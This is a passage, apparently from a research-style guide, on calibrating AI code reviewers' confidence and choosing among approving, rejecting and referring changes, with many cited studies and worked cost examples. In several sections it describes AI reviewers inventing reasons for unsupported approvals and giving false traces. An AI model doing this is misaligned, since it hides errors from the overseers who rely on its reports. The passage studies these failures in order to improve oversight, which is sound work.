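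In the main comparison, with three judges and four datasets, this ranker had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.79, against 0.58 to 0.75 for Simulated Annotators. It needed about 3,000 training examples for each dataset. Its training rewards only putting the scores in the right order, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the verdict is right, and the overseer still has to calibrate the scores.

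Radharapu and colleagues instead trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations at the end of its answer. They trained it on the Brier score, so it outputs probabilities directly. On questions with known answers, its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.08, much lower than that of stated confidence or agreement, and it needed only one run of the judge. But the probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling model access rarely give. On an easier dataset it was underconfident, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six of the main judges.

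### Decision models, and a test with the right answer removed

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that reads a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Other developers soon released similar models, known as decision models. Such a model is an extreme case of a reviewer that cannot justify its verdict, since it gives a confidence but never a reason.

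In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested four decision models and six generative models, the ordinary kind that write text, on the 5,314 test questions in CaseHOLD. Each question gives a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model must choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cites that case for. The best decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, scored 88.1%. The best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 88.2% and cost 55 times as much.

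He then added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the questions, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The models should have chosen "none of these" for those questions, but often didn't.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
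| pplx-decider (decision) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (generative) | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (generative) | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (generative) | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The other three generative models chose a wrong holding 62% to 86% of the time. Jev was the most cautious model, though it also rejected a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. But pplx-decider, the most accurate decision model on the standard test, chose a wrong holding more than half the time, so the results don't show that decision models are cautious in general.

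pplx-decider's probabilities held more information than its answers. Its probability for "none of these" separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.887, the best of the four models. An overseer could therefore have it answer "none" at a lower probability. If it answered "none" to 4.2% of the answerable questions, as Gemini did, it would also do so for 57.7% of the unanswerable ones, up from 43.5%. Gemini would still do slightly better, at 62.2%. The generative models used their lowest non-zero reasoning settings, so they might have done better with more reasoning.

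In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was right but it chose one, its confidence averaged 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the two decision models he ran on the same questions.

Demir compared two models' answers, accepting Gemini's only when pplx-decider agreed. This reduced the share of questions with wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, but increased the share that people reviewed unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

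In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges on nine sets of human ratings and examined Jev's most confident errors. Generative judges repeated 96.0% of those errors, compared with about 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that a second model catches many low-confidence errors but few high-confidence ones.

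The payment reviewer faces something like Demir's altered questions. It can find "approve" much more likely than "reject" even when the material it has read lacks the fact that decides between them. An overseer may learn more by adding a third option, "the material does not settle this", and checking what probability the reviewer gives it.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Mahmud's reviewers became more accurate when they gave the reason first, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the accuracy of small Qwen 3 judges by about 10 percentage points. The effect of reasoning on confidence depends on which signal the overseer reads.

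Written reasoning makes token probabilities a worse measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared models that answer questions about images with and without written reasoning, and measured how well confidence ranked the answers, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). On mathematical questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ranking score of its token probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219. The reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the answer is easy to predict whether or not it is right.

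Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on general questions about images by blanking out the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, nearly the 0.498 that the model scored without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

On the mathematical questions, agreement across ten samples improved from 0.345 to 0.684 with reasoning. The model reasons from the beginning for each sample, so a conclusion that depends on one lucky or unlucky line of thought won't keep recurring.

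Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar narrowing in judges of text. After reasoning, the judges put most of their probability on a single score. When the researchers took the probability-weighted average of the scores, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning mostly helped when the judge just had to choose the better of two texts.

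Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than models that answer directly, although making them think for longer doesn't reliably help. By contrast, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on judging how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. The model's overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with 384 thinking tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that deeper reasoning raised models' confidence in answers that stayed wrong.

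In newer models the effect depends on the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. The later figure was often better, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve this kind of problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether the answer it reached is right.

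A reviewer should reason before giving a verdict because that improves accuracy, but the overseer shouldn't trust the verdict's token probability afterward as a measure of confidence. Agreement across fresh reviews is safer if the overseer has enough compute to run them. The overseer should also record the reviewer's confidence before it starts to reason. If its confidence then rises sharply but it has found nothing anyone can check, the reasoning may have made it more confident without making the verdict more likely to be right.

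### Which past verdicts to count

All these scores need to be checked against past verdicts, and the choice of verdicts can matter more than the choice of score. Radharapu and colleagues measured the ECE of the same six judges' stated confidence on two benchmarks. It was between 0.01 and 0.08 on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, and between 0.11 and 0.26 on the harder JudgeBench. A judge that always says it is nearly certain looks well calibrated on easy cases.

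Agnihotri and Kapoor saw the same thing with their own decision model, calibrated on a general set of mathematics answers. On problems that the model being trained usually failed, the decision model gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being right, but only 17% were right.

The better confidence signal for one group of cases may not be the better one for another. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on multiple-choice questions. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages token probability had a lower expected calibration error (0.429, compared with 0.561 for stated confidence). Testing only in English would not have revealed this difference.

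Unsupported verdicts are probably right less often than supported ones, because a reviewer often lacks a reason when it couldn't follow part of the work. Qi and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they scored verdicts by features of the judge's written analysis, such as the share of its steps that agree with the verdict and the share of its quotations that appear in the source. On three kinds of factual check, the 18% to 23% of verdicts with the lowest scores contained 71% to 88% of the errors. But in the RealCritic ratings, verdicts with poor critiques were right slightly more often than those with good ones. An overseer therefore can't assume a standard gap in accuracy and has to measure the gap for its own reviewer.

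A reviewer should base its confidence in a hunch on how often its past unsupported verdicts were right. Suppose a reviewer has given 1,000 verdicts. It was right in 912 of the 960 that had checkable reasons and in 30 of the 40 that had none. It was right 94% of the time overall but only 75% of the time on hunches, so its confidence in its hunch about the payment change should be 75%. Verdicts whose stated reasons turned out to be false should be counted with the 40.

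Forty cases are not many. If 30 of 40 were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. A narrower group would fit the payment change better but contain even fewer cases. Suppose that only five of the 40 were about payments and three of those were right. The overseer can combine the two records by treating the wider one as if it were a fixed number of extra cases, say ten:

(3 + 10 × 0.75) ÷ (5 + 10) = 0.70.

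As more payment cases come in, they outweigh the ten borrowed ones. Ten reflects a judgment about how similar payment changes are to the rest. Splitting the record may gain little if the groups are alike. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), fitting the calibration locally instead of once for all cases typically lowered the expected calibration error by 0.03 or less, and sometimes not at all.

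The overseer can use the other signals to separate better hunches from worse ones, as long as it calibrates those signals on unsupported verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model needed only about a hundred labelled cases for this kind of calibration. If the reviewer ran its usual tests before each of the 40 past hunches, the 0.70 includes the effect of passing them, and only passing a new kind of test should raise it.

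If nobody examines approved changes until a customer complains, flawed approvals count as right until then, and the reviewer's record makes it look more accurate than it is. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the approvals. A new reviewer has no record, so its overseer should start from how often similar changes turn out to be sound.

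## What an unsupported approval costs those who rely on it

Suppose the payment reviewer approves the change without mentioning that it couldn't trace one branch. If the change is flawed, some customers will pay twice. Even if the change is sound, this approval looks like all the others, so the overseer doesn't know that it needed a second look. The harm grows when other people and models act on the approval.

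### Finding the errors among 930 approvals

Suppose a reviewer has approved 930 changes, of which 30 are flawed. It had no checkable reason for 150 of the approvals, and those 150 include 24 of the flawed changes.

| Approvals | Number | Flawed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With checkable reasons | 780 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Unsupported | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| All | 930 | 30 | 3.2% |

The overseer has time to recheck 150 changes. We assume for now that a recheck never misses a flaw. If the reviewer marked its unsupported approvals, the overseer rechecks those and finds 24 errors. If it didn't, the overseer must choose at random and can expect to find about 5 (150 × 30 ÷ 930 = 4.8). Finding 24 that way would take about 744 rechecks.

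The mark helps the overseer find errors because unsupported approvals are wrong about five times as often as approvals in general. It wouldn't help if they were wrong no more often, as in the RealCritic ratings.

When the reviewer invents a reason for an unsupported approval, that approval is no longer marked as unsupported. Suppose the reviewer does this for half of its unsupported approvals, including 12 of the flawed ones. The overseer rechecks the 75 that are still marked and finds 12 errors. It spreads its other 75 rechecks over the remaining 855 approvals and finds one or two more. The number of errors found falls from 24 to about 14.

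### Reasons that persuade people without helping them

The overseer in this example checks perfectly. Real overseers usually read the reviewer's reasons first, and the reasons affect how they check. Zhu and colleagues use the term error verifiability for how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, they have a rater judge each answer without its justification and then with it. The answer can be right or wrong, and so can the first judgment, which gives four groups. The score is

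v = (R₁ + R₀ + W₁ + W₀) ÷ 4,

where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The subscript is 1 if the rater's first judgment was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be correct 90% of the time, but scores only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

The 19 students in one study did slightly worse with justifications, but AI raters that answered immediately, without reasoning, improved from 55.0% to 84.8%. Part of that rise comes from how the researchers selected the answers, because they chose ones that quick judgments had often gotten wrong. Still, a justification probably helps most when the reader couldn't have judged the answer alone.

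The training of one small model, Tulu 3.1, suggests why more accurate models tended to score lower. Developers often finish training a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Before Tulu went through this stage, raters who had at first accepted one of its wrong answers to a school maths problem rejected it 71.7% of the time after reading the justification. That fell to 60.2% after the stage, apparently because the training had made the bad justifications more convincing.

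Zhu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to make a model sound as unsure as it is. They ranked answers by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones in hedged language, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. If low confidence had identified the wrong answers, hedging only some of the answers should have worked best. In most settings, hedging none or all of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. New information worked better. On maths problems, comparing an answer with other attempts and pointing out the disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

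This isn't a reason to leave unsupported approvals unmarked. An engineer can act on a note such as "I did not trace this branch" because it describes what the reviewer did, whereas a hedge expresses the model's confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam questions in science and maths, and paid a bonus for each answer judged correctly. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

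| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw a one-sided argument were more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Participants didn't notice the problem with one-sided arguments, which they rated helpful 83% of the time, more often than anything else they saw.

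Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but not their average accuracy, and that persuasive ones slowed them down. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People got 72.5% right with the AI's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone, while the AI alone got 60%. Even so, they corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers.

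One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, while the engineer has to open other files to check a claim about the late-answer routine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that when an AI cites sources, few people inspect the evidence in them.

### People who check less over time

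Programmers describe the same problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of what drives it. Many of the writers say that they or their colleagues skim AI-written code because there is too much of it. Several say that tidy code makes this worse, and one writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Some also worry about comprehension debt, which builds up when a team merges code that nobody understands and later has to repair it. These are opinions, often from enthusiasts and vendors, and Agarwal and colleagues offer their theory for others to test.

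*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Changes also waited 3.5 times as long for a review. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience remained after allowing for the date and the size of the change, and that approvals of human-written code didn't rise over the same months. But about a third of reviewers didn't show the pattern, and some of the rise may be justified if people learned which agents to trust.

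Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to go the other way. The share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Both trends can be real if more changes now get a human review but each review is less thorough. An AI reviewer's approval probably gives a busy person another reason to skim the change.

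*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that it is meaningless to approve AI-written work without understanding it. The paper focuses on AI companies, where models write most of the code, and quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Under one proposal, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The contributors can use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For every important aspect of the work, at least one contributor has to show that they understood that aspect when they approved the work. If the contributors fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they fix the gap.

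The auditors only need to check a random sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if f = 25% and 90 if f = 5%. Likewise, 150 random rechecks of the 930 approvals have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. The overseer would learn that the reviewer makes mistakes but would still leave about 25 of the 30 errors in place.

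Approval from an AI reviewer with a good measured record is evidence that the code works, even if nobody understands why, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for it. The word does fit the approval of an engineer who approves the payment change only because the AI reviewer did. The change then has two approvals, but both rest on one judgment. Comprehension audits would expose this, but they are still a proposal, and a team can understand a change and still be wrong about it.

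### Looking where the reviewer looked

An engineer who checks carefully may still check the wrong part. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed programs with planted faults, and some started from an automated review. Those who did usually kept the faults it listed and found hardly any others. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which recounts the experiment, adds that the 29 professional developers concentrated on the places the review pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers with the automated review also found no more of the serious faults than those without it, and saved no time.

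This matters most when AI reviewers and people notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares their comments on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of people's, while 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of people's were about something missing. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because instruction files, unlike ordinary code, often have no test of whether a rule belongs in them.

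The important fact about the payment change is also an omission, since nothing checks the late-answer branch. If the reviewer fills its report with true remarks about the retry limit and the passing tests, the engineer will probably look at those. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

### Why detailed reasons can also lead to more rejections

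In the evidence so far, reasons have mostly made people more willing to accept, but they can make an AI overseer less willing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgments from five models acting as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw excerpts from customer reviews, and when the restaurant failed a requirement, one excerpt always revealed it. The researchers varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. They also varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. In the longest traces, the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement, sometimes falsely.

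The overseers caught nearly every bad recommendation whatever the trace contained, but they rejected more good ones as the traces became more detailed. When the excerpts had no labels, the worst affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of good recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest one. Its average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Two Claude Opus models changed little.

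Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, with and without an explanation. Ordinary explanations made the judges reject fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones.

| Task and condition | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected |
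|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (unlabelled excerpts), no trace | 99% | 39% |
| Restaurants (unlabelled excerpts), detailed trace | 100% | 60% |
| Images, no explanation | 42% | 23% |
| Images, plain explanation | 30% | 13% |

Both studies use signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell good work from bad from how readily it rejects. The usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of bad work rejected) − z(share of good work rejected),

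where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the image averages in the table, d′ is 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them. For the restaurants, Chen and colleagues report 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with a detailed one. The judges' ability hardly changed in either study. What changed was how much doubt they needed before rejecting, and it moved in opposite directions.

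The direction seems to depend on whether the judge can see the flaw for itself. The restaurant overseers could read the decisive excerpt, so a false trace didn't hide the flaw. But each claim in the trace gave them one more thing to confirm, and they often rejected a recommendation when they couldn't confirm a claim. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections with unlabelled excerpts, the overseer said it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labelling the excerpts eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's wrongful rejection rate with the longest trace from 96% to 65%. Yet three of the five models still rejected more good work as the traces grew, partly because they treated "not proven" as "wrong".

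The image judges had the decisive evidence too, but they read it poorly and caught only 42% of wrong answers unaided. A plausible explanation filled in what they couldn't see. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, the judges became much more likely to reject answers, even correct ones. The maths justifications that Zhu and colleagues studied are closer to the image case, because readers have to find the error themselves.

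An invented reason for approving the payment change can therefore do harm in two ways. An overseer that can't open the configuration may accept the claim that the routine cancels duplicate charges. A more suspicious overseer may try to confirm the claim, fail, and send back a change that was sound. In the restaurant study, the detailed traces prevented so few misses that they were worth having only if a miss did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

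### An approval that becomes evidence

A second reviewer often sees the first one's conclusion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists some ways this happens, including through a score attached to a revised document, a label from an earlier stage, or the result of a previous round. A reviewer with tools might be expected to ignore a mistaken verdict once it has checked the work itself.

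Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They recorded each judge's verdict, then added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the added sentence said that some requirements were unmet.

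In two thirds to three quarters of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges reversed themselves more often after longer investigations, so more checking wouldn't have helped.

More confident wording had a larger effect. Crediting the claim to an earlier AI judge had a substantial effect, though smaller than crediting it to an expert. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that falsely reported failure did more damage than notes that falsely reported success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs and the closest of the five to code review.

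When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been wrong on its own, a note pointing the other way corrected it 30% of the time, while notes overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. Suppose a second reviewer, working alone, would reject 20 of the 24 flawed changes among the unsupported approvals and 12 of the 126 sound ones. If the first approval affects it at Sonnet's rates, it will approve about four flawed changes (18% of 20) and about four sound ones (30% of 12) that it would otherwise have rejected. For payment code, the harm from those flawed changes outweighs the benefit of approving the sound ones. An AI reviewer's approval would probably overturn fewer verdicts, both correct and incorrect, than an expert's note.

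Telling the judge to distrust earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The first reviewer may preserve some of the benefit by passing on a request instead of a verdict. Brown and colleagues found that asking a judge to check for a problem swayed it far less than asserting that the problem was there. A request such as "Check which routine handles a late answer" tells the second reviewer where to look without stating a conclusion.

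### What a trained model inherits

When a reviewer's verdicts serve as rewards, the model trained on them can learn the reviewer's mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Two small models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The grader was an AI judge in some runs and an answer key in others.

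The damage from wrong approvals was mostly limited to the training questions. On those, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised what that judge rewarded. On new questions the difference was only 3 points. But a lenient judge's student never learned to abstain, and this affected new questions too. Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with a lenient judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

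Wrong rejections spread much further. Under a strict setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known before training, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, because it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In another test, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a grader that was otherwise about as lenient as the answer key, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

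This didn't show in the usual totals. A student trained with a strict judge refused about as many questions it knew the answer to overall as one trained with random rejections at the same rate, but its refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five had the same doubt.

When a reviewer is used in training, an unsupported rejection may do more harm than an unsupported approval if it falls repeatedly on the same kind of work. A reviewer that rejected every retry it couldn't trace might teach a model to stop writing retries. Approvals can also teach a habit if they depend on form. In all eight of Yue and Vance's runs where the grader favoured long answers, the student wrote longer answers to new questions, so a reviewer that approves tidy code on a hunch might mainly teach tidiness. They tested only short factual answers and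 small models, and nobody knows yet how far the result applies to code.

### Human review is fallible and slow too

All these costs depend on what would happen without the AI reviewer. Human reviewers also approve without comment, miss planted flaws and get tired. AI reviewers find some faults that people would never have looked for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI had opened the authors' code and found problems there, which a human reviewer wouldn't normally do. In two notes, the scientists wrote that they had checked the AI's point using Claude Code, which is also an AI.

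Human reviewers are also slow. Agarwal and colleagues quote programmers who expect review to become either shallow or automated because code now arrives faster than anyone can read it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's similar prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. Sending every unsupported approval to a person could create the queue that the AI reviewer was meant to remove.

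These are good reasons to use AI reviewers, and they make it more important to mark unsupported approvals. Suppose each of the 150 rechecks takes an engineer 20 minutes, for a total of 50 hours. Finding each error takes about two hours if the reviewer marks its unsupported approvals and about ten if it doesn't. If engineers miss half the flaws they look at, they find 12 errors with marks and two or three without, which is still a fivefold advantage.

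But the overseer shouldn't spend all 150 rechecks on marked approvals. If nobody checks the supported ones, their six errors will remain, and nobody will notice if the reviewer starts inventing reasons. Moving 20 rechecks to a random sample of supported approvals would leave about three of the 24 errors uncaught, but it would give the overseer some warning if the marks stop being reliable.

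## Choosing between a verdict, an abstention and a referral

The payment reviewer can approve the change, reject it or refer it to an engineer. The best choice depends on p, the probability that the change is sound, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. C. K. Chow worked out a general rule for such choices in 1957, for character-recognition machines that sometimes receive characters too unclear to classify.

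### Chow's rule with three actions

Let one unit of cost be the $50 that an engineer's check costs. A wrong approval then costs 20 units, the $1,000 of the earlier example. Suppose that a wrong rejection costs 4, because the programmer spends time looking for a flaw that doesn't exist, and that a right verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- approve: 20 × (1 − p)
- reject: 4 × p
- refer: 1

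The expected loss from approving is no greater than from referring when 20 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.95. The expected loss from rejecting is no greater than from referring when 4 × p ≤ 1, which means p ≤ 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.95, the reviewer should refer the change.

After two clean checks, the payment reviewer had p = 0.87. The expected loss was 2.6 for approving, 3.5 for rejecting and 1 for referring. It should therefore refer the change, even though it leans towards approval and is probably right.

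In the usual textbook version, every error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, so the cut-offs are c and 1 − c. The cut-offs here are not symmetric because charging customers twice is worse than wasting a programmer's afternoon.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, so the reviewer doesn't need an exact value for p. The payment reviewer would refer the change at 0.70, the figure from its record of hunches, just as it would at 0.87.

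Errors in the reviewer's reported probability matter more near a cut-off. If it reports 0.96 when the true figure is 0.86, it approves at an expected loss of 2.8, compared with 1 for a referral. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An overseer can avoid this problem by choosing the cut-offs from past cases with known outcomes.

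### When referral is expensive or unavailable

If a referral carries a loss of r, the reviewer should approve at p ≥ 1 − r/20, reject at p ≤ r/4, and refer in between. The referral range shrinks as r rises and disappears once r exceeds 3.33.

| Cost of a referral | Reject at or below | Approve at or above | Choice at p = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.975 | Refer |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Refer |
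| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Refer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Approve |
| Over 3.33, or no referral possible | 0.83 | 0.83 | Approve |

If nobody is available to ask, the rule favours approving a payment change that the reviewer couldn't fully trace, because rejecting it has a higher expected cost on these figures. The result depends heavily on the cost of a double charge. If a wrong approval cost 40 instead of 20, the expected cost would be 5.2 for approving and 3.5 for rejecting, so the reviewer should reject.

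A referral can also be a greater burden in some cases than in others, and the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this. An engineer who already has the payment configuration open can settle the question in a minute. Asking the same question at three in the morning may be a greater burden than the reviewer's doubt justifies.

So far we have assumed that the engineer is always right. Suppose instead that the engineer misses half of the flaws but never flags sound work. The expected loss from a referral is then 1 + 10 × (1 − p), or 2.3 at p = 0.87, which is still slightly better than approving. But referral is now the best choice only when p is between 0.79 and 0.90, a narrower range than before. Below 0.79 the reviewer should reject the change, because the engineer would miss too many flaws.

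If engineers have time for only a few referrals, they should take the cases where the reviewer's best alternative has the highest expected loss, which aren't always the ones it finds most uncertain. The reviewer is less certain about a change at p = 0.5 than about the payment change, but it can reject the first at an expected loss of 2. Its best alternative to referring the payment change is to approve it at an expected loss of 2.6, so the engineer should look at the payment change first.

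The expected loss from abstaining without a referral depends on what the overseer's system does when it gets no verdict, so a reviewer that doesn't know this default can't tell whether abstaining is cautious. If changes merge unless someone objects, an abstention works as an approval, with an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p). If changes need an approval to merge, it works as a rejection until somebody notices. A training program can often discard the example with very little loss.

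### Coverage and the error rate among accepted verdicts

Overseers often can't quantify the harm of each mistake, but they may know how many mistakes they can tolerate. They can set a maximum error rate and accept a verdict only when the reviewer's confidence is above some threshold. This is called selective prediction. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of verdicts that are accepted, and the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

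We can see how the two measures relate by sorting past verdicts from most to least confident, accepting them one at a time, and plotting the error rate against coverage. If the confidence score is useful, the curve tends to rise, because the less confident verdicts contain more of the errors. If the score is no better than chance, the curve is roughly flat. Abstaining then discards right and wrong verdicts in the same proportion, so it doesn't lower the error rate.

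Badshah and colleagues measured how much two judges could cover on MT-Bench at different error rates:

| Permitted error rate | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

Llama and Qwen were both wrong about a quarter of the time when they had to judge every pair. But at a 10% error rate, Llama could judge more than twice as many pairs as Qwen because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. At a 5% error rate, neither model was very useful.

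Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 keeps the error rate to 10% only if the confidence is well calibrated. On MT-Bench, this rule gave error rates between 18% and 25% for the four judges that Badshah and colleagues tested.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Jung and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical test on about 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. They want a judge's accepted verdicts to agree with most people at least, say, 90% of the time.

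They start with a threshold close to 1, so that only the most confident verdicts pass, and count how many of those are wrong. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate that would still have at least a 10% chance of producing so few errors. They lower the threshold a little and repeat both steps until the bound rises above 10%, then keep the previous threshold.

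For example, five errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a bound of about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. Six errors give a bound slightly above 10%, so the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate is only 6%. The bound is higher than the observed rate to allow for chance in the selection of labelled cases.

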